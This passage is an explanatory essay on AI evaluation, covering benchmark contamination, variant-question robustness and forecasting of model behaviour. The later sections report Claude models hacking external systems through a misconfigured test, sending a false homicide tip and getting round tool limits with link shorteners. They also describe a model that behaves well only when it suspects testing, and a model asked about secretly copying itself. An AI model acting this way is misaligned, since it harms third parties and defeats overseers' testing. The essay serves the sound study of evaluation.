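To place an input in one of the three regions, testers need the training data and a statement of where the system should work. Outsiders have neither for most general-purpose language models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text and keep most of the contents secret. They also offer the same model for poems, tax questions and computer code, so no document sets out an operating domain. A bank that builds a customer assistant on such a model can define an operating domain for the assistant, but its customers can still type anything. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10¹⁰⁰ different inputs of 20 tokens.

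Without the training data, testers can't draw a held-out sample from the same source or measure how far a new question is from the nearest training example. A correct answer to a published question is also hard to interpret. That question, or many like it, may have been in the training data, or the model may have learned a rule that also works on questions unlike any in its data. The answer is evidence about the modelled region only if the model learned such a rule.

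A test is contaminated when some of its questions appear in a model's training data. Suppose 20% of the questions have leaked, and a model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the others. Its score is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. If a tester knew that at most 20% had leaked, they could assume the worst case, in which the model got every leaked question right, and conclude that its accuracy on the rest is at least (67 − 20)/80, or 59%. If up to half might have leaked, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 34%.

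### How test questions get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways benchmark questions can enter a model's training data. Developers may copy the benchmark's files from the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also use a set of practice examples that resembles the benchmark, and some deliberately include the questions to raise their scores.

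*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after exact copies of test questions are deleted from the training data, paraphrases, fragments of solutions and text generated by other models can remain and lead a model to the right answer.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of a deliberate leak by further training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one of three sets of worked examples. The second set included all 1,245 questions from six benchmarks, three times each.

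| Further training | AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | Minerva Math | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 21.7% | 34.0% | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus the benchmarks | 40.0% | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 60.0% | 37.5% | 61.2% |

The leak raised the average by 10.8 points, and it raised the Minerva Math score by more than 1.2 million clean examples did. But the contaminated model still failed 60% of the AIME questions after training on each one three times, so a mediocre score does not rule out contamination. Contamination may also be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported in November that it had worsened sharply within a month, even in base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

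### New questions and secret ones

The simplest precaution is to write questions after the model's training has ended. There are often few such questions. AIME has 30 a year, and by Hoeffding's inequality a score on 30 questions has a margin of error of 25 percentage points. The questions also can't be assumed new to the developer's next model, whose training data may include them. Even a newly written question may restate an old one.

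A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder, so a lower score doesn't prove contamination. Testers can check for this by giving both sets of questions to an older model that was trained before either set appeared. If the model under test scores 80% on last year's exam and 70% on this year's, and the older model scores 60% and 55%, about half of the ten-point drop probably comes from harder questions.

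Test questions stay useful for longer if they are kept secret. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. The problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The mathematician Terence Tao expected them to remain too hard for AI for several years. The best models solved fewer than 2% when the benchmark appeared in November 2024, and OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2% a few months later. If the problems stayed secret, memorised answers cannot explain this progress. But testers usually have to send their questions to the company that runs the model, so secrecy depends partly on what that company does with them.

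### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for test questions, and outsiders can too when a developer publishes the data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes such a search. The team split each benchmark question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and looked for those runs in every training document. It removed matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, though it had not finished cleaning two of its collections when it compiled the figures.

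Few documents matched a test question. The highest rate was 0.026%, in the worked examples used to teach reasoning. But 0.026% of a collection of 10 million documents would be 2,600 documents, enough to contain every question in a benchmark of 1,000. The share of test questions that appear in some document is therefore more informative than the share of documents that contain a test question.

The search also misses reworded or translated questions, as the team acknowledges. For example, "If a train travels 60 miles in 90 minutes, what is its average speed?" shares no run of eight words with "What average speed takes a train 60 miles in an hour and a half?" Searching for shorter runs would catch more rewordings but also flag more documents that don't contain the question. With the full training data, testers could instead find the text closest in meaning to each question and plot accuracy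 against how close the match is. They would learn where that model's results hold, but the findings would not carry over to a closed model trained on different data.

### Close variants of easy questions

Testers who can't see the training data can change a question slightly and check whether the model still answers correctly. If the model does much worse on changed versions of a published question, it probably relied on memorization. Variants of new questions instead measure how consistently the model performs on cases that look alike to people.

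Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a benchmark of this second kind at Google. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team built the test in four steps:

1. They wrote 321 questions that are easy for people. Each had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries.
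2. They wrote four variants of each, with new names, a different order or a changed layout, but the same underlying task. Each variant also had to make some model fail. This produced 315 complete families.
3. Four people answered each original question with nothing but pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The team dropped the 64 families whose original question fewer than three of them got right.
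4. An audit removed another 115 families, for example because a question was ambiguous. The team then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. For each question, this is the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct. It is 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are, and 1/15 if four are. The family's score is the product of these probabilities for its four questions, so a single wrong answer among the 24 lowers the score from 1 to 1/3.

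| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on whole families. Some drop is inevitable because completing a family takes 16 correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and random, it would complete only 70% of the families. It completed 92% because its errors were concentrated in about 11 of the 544 questions. It got those wrong almost every time and got nearly all the others right every time.

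A model that erred at random on any question, once in 45 answers, would have the same 2.2% error rate. Asking that model again would usually correct the mistake, but asking GPT-6.2 Astra again would rarely help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions they never got right and half from questions they got right only sometimes.

### Gaps inside familiar ground

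A model that lacked a skill should fail most of the questions in a family that requires it. Kelly and colleagues found little sign of this. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had only one wrong answer out of four. Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four questions correctly in 80.5% of the families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions were unrelated. Seeing a model pass three versions of a question therefore tells a tester only a little about whether it will pass the fourth.

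Different models often had gaps in the same place. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 tries, and gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it appears.

People are also bad at judging which questions will be hard for a model. The human volunteers did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). The models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical and rule-following ones. Visual mistakes, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up about 73% of the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning barely helped with these. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose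 from 55% to 98% on mathematical tasks when it could reason for longer, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, models solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the altered detail.

The team chose questions that had already made some model fail, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing, and they scored about the same on the originals and the variants, so the selection did not single out their mistakes. Many of the images came from a Gemini model, and another Gemini model graded the answers, though OpenAI's models ranked first and second. Nobody tested people on whole families. The volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, and if their errors were independent, they would answer 16 in a row correctly only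 21% of the time. The results are therefore better evidence that models perform unevenly than that they are less consistent than people.

### From a harmless test to real use

A model may also behave differently in use than in a test. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that the answers are a poor guide to how agents behave. Agents are programs that connect a language model to tools so that it can act.

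In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, a tester tells a model that a new version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. An agent in a real office would find the news in a cheerful email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would ask it a question, and it could do anything its tools allow. The model's inputs, possible actions, interactions with its surroundings and internal processing all differ, and any of these differences could change what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and treat the question as open.

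Testers can reduce these differences by running the whole agent in a realistic setting, but they can't remove all of them. A test of a model that nobody yet trusts has to be harmless, so the model's payments go to a simulated bank and its emails are never delivered. To be useful after the test, the model must be able to take some actions with real effects. Situations in which it could do serious harm therefore never occur in the test but sometimes occur in use, and reweighting the test results can't make up for their absence.

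A capable model with aims its developers did not intend could behave well whenever a situation might be a test, and misbehave only when it could not be one. It would need to recognise only a few real situations in which misbehaviour would succeed. The date could be enough of a clue if every test carried this year's date and the model was still in use next year.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

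- Testers can make the setting more realistic by building it from records of earlier use and simulating the tools' responses in detail. The records come from earlier models, which people may have trusted with less.
- They can measure how well the model tells tests from real use, by asking it, reading its reasoning or examining its activations. To check such a measure, they need examples from the model's own real use, which do not exist before release.
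- They can create two sets of harmless situations, one that looks like a test and one that looks real, and compare the model's behaviour. A model that recognised both as tests could behave equally well in both.
- They can have people search for clues that give a test away, and use the results to estimate what a model of roughly human ability could notice. The estimate does not cover clues that everyone missed, or models that are better at finding them.

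Testers can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. That search had missed the set of records containing the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

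### An action the instructions did not rule out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes a clearer example of an unmodelled case. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions."

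On 18 July, the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and used the page's form to send an invented tip about someone seen in the area. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

The list of forbidden actions was like an operating domain with a missing parameter. Sending the tip did not clearly break any stated rule, just as the warm-air take-off was within every stated limit. The difficulty was in thinking of the case, since anyone shown it in advance would have known the right answer.

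In the report's other categories, a restriction usually did exist, but the evaluators had failed to foresee a way around it. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact, but it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

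### Forecasting the results of new tests

Evaluators can't test every situation, but they can check whether they understand a model well enough to predict its behaviour in situations they haven't tested. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, calls such a check a prediction evaluation. With a regulator and a developer, it would work as follows:

1. The developer submits a model with the results of its own tests.
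2. The regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. It could also change the tools the model may use, or the task itself.
3. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer, who cannot run them.
4. The developer predicts whether the model will pass each one.
5. The regulator runs the tests and scores the predictions.

This procedure measures how well people understand a system, whereas a held-out test measures the system itself. If evaluators correctly forecast results on tests unlike the earlier ones, that is evidence that their understanding extends into the modelled region. If their forecasts fail beyond a certain point, their understanding stops there. Someone still has to decide how the model should behave, because the forecasts cover only what it will do.

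Chan treats 50% accuracy as chance, but this baseline can be too low. If the model passes 80 of 100 new tests, a developer who always answers "pass" will be right 80% of the time. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. With 100 tests, each group's accuracy has a margin of error of 13.6 points, so detecting a small advantage would require many more tests.

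Underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, but if a regulator punished underestimates more heavily, developers could overestimate everything. Chan proposes judging the reasons behind each forecast, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan also concedes that it may be simpler to run more tests and skip the forecasts. That would give results for more cases, but it would not show whether anyone can predict the next result. Accurate forecasts of test results also do not guarantee accurate forecasts of real use. For example, OpenAI's forecast of how often a new model would use its browser as a calculator was far too low.

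The trials so far have mostly used programs as forecasters, not the people who would vouch for a model:

- *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had language models predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the tests. They had trouble with exact scores but could give useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder. This also held for results published after the forecasters' training had ended, so they were not just recalling them.
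- *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained a program to forecast how a small reasoning model would respond to changes in a question. On a withheld category of numerical questions, its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the actual results, compared with 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.32 for GPT-5.4, which had no such training.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared ways of predicting results on nine evaluations of behaviour, including bias and lying under pressure. In one example, the forecast for how often a model would give in to a user was simply the average for other models. It had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual results, without using any information about the model in question.

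The last result gives a baseline for claims to understand a particular model, because a forecaster who knows only how models in general behave can already do better than chance. Kelly and colleagues' data suggest that this would also hold for easy questions. A model's success on three versions of a question only weakly predicted its success on the fourth, whereas other models' failures on the fourth would have been a useful warning. An evaluator who relied on how hard the questions seemed would tend to rank the kinds of task in the wrong order.
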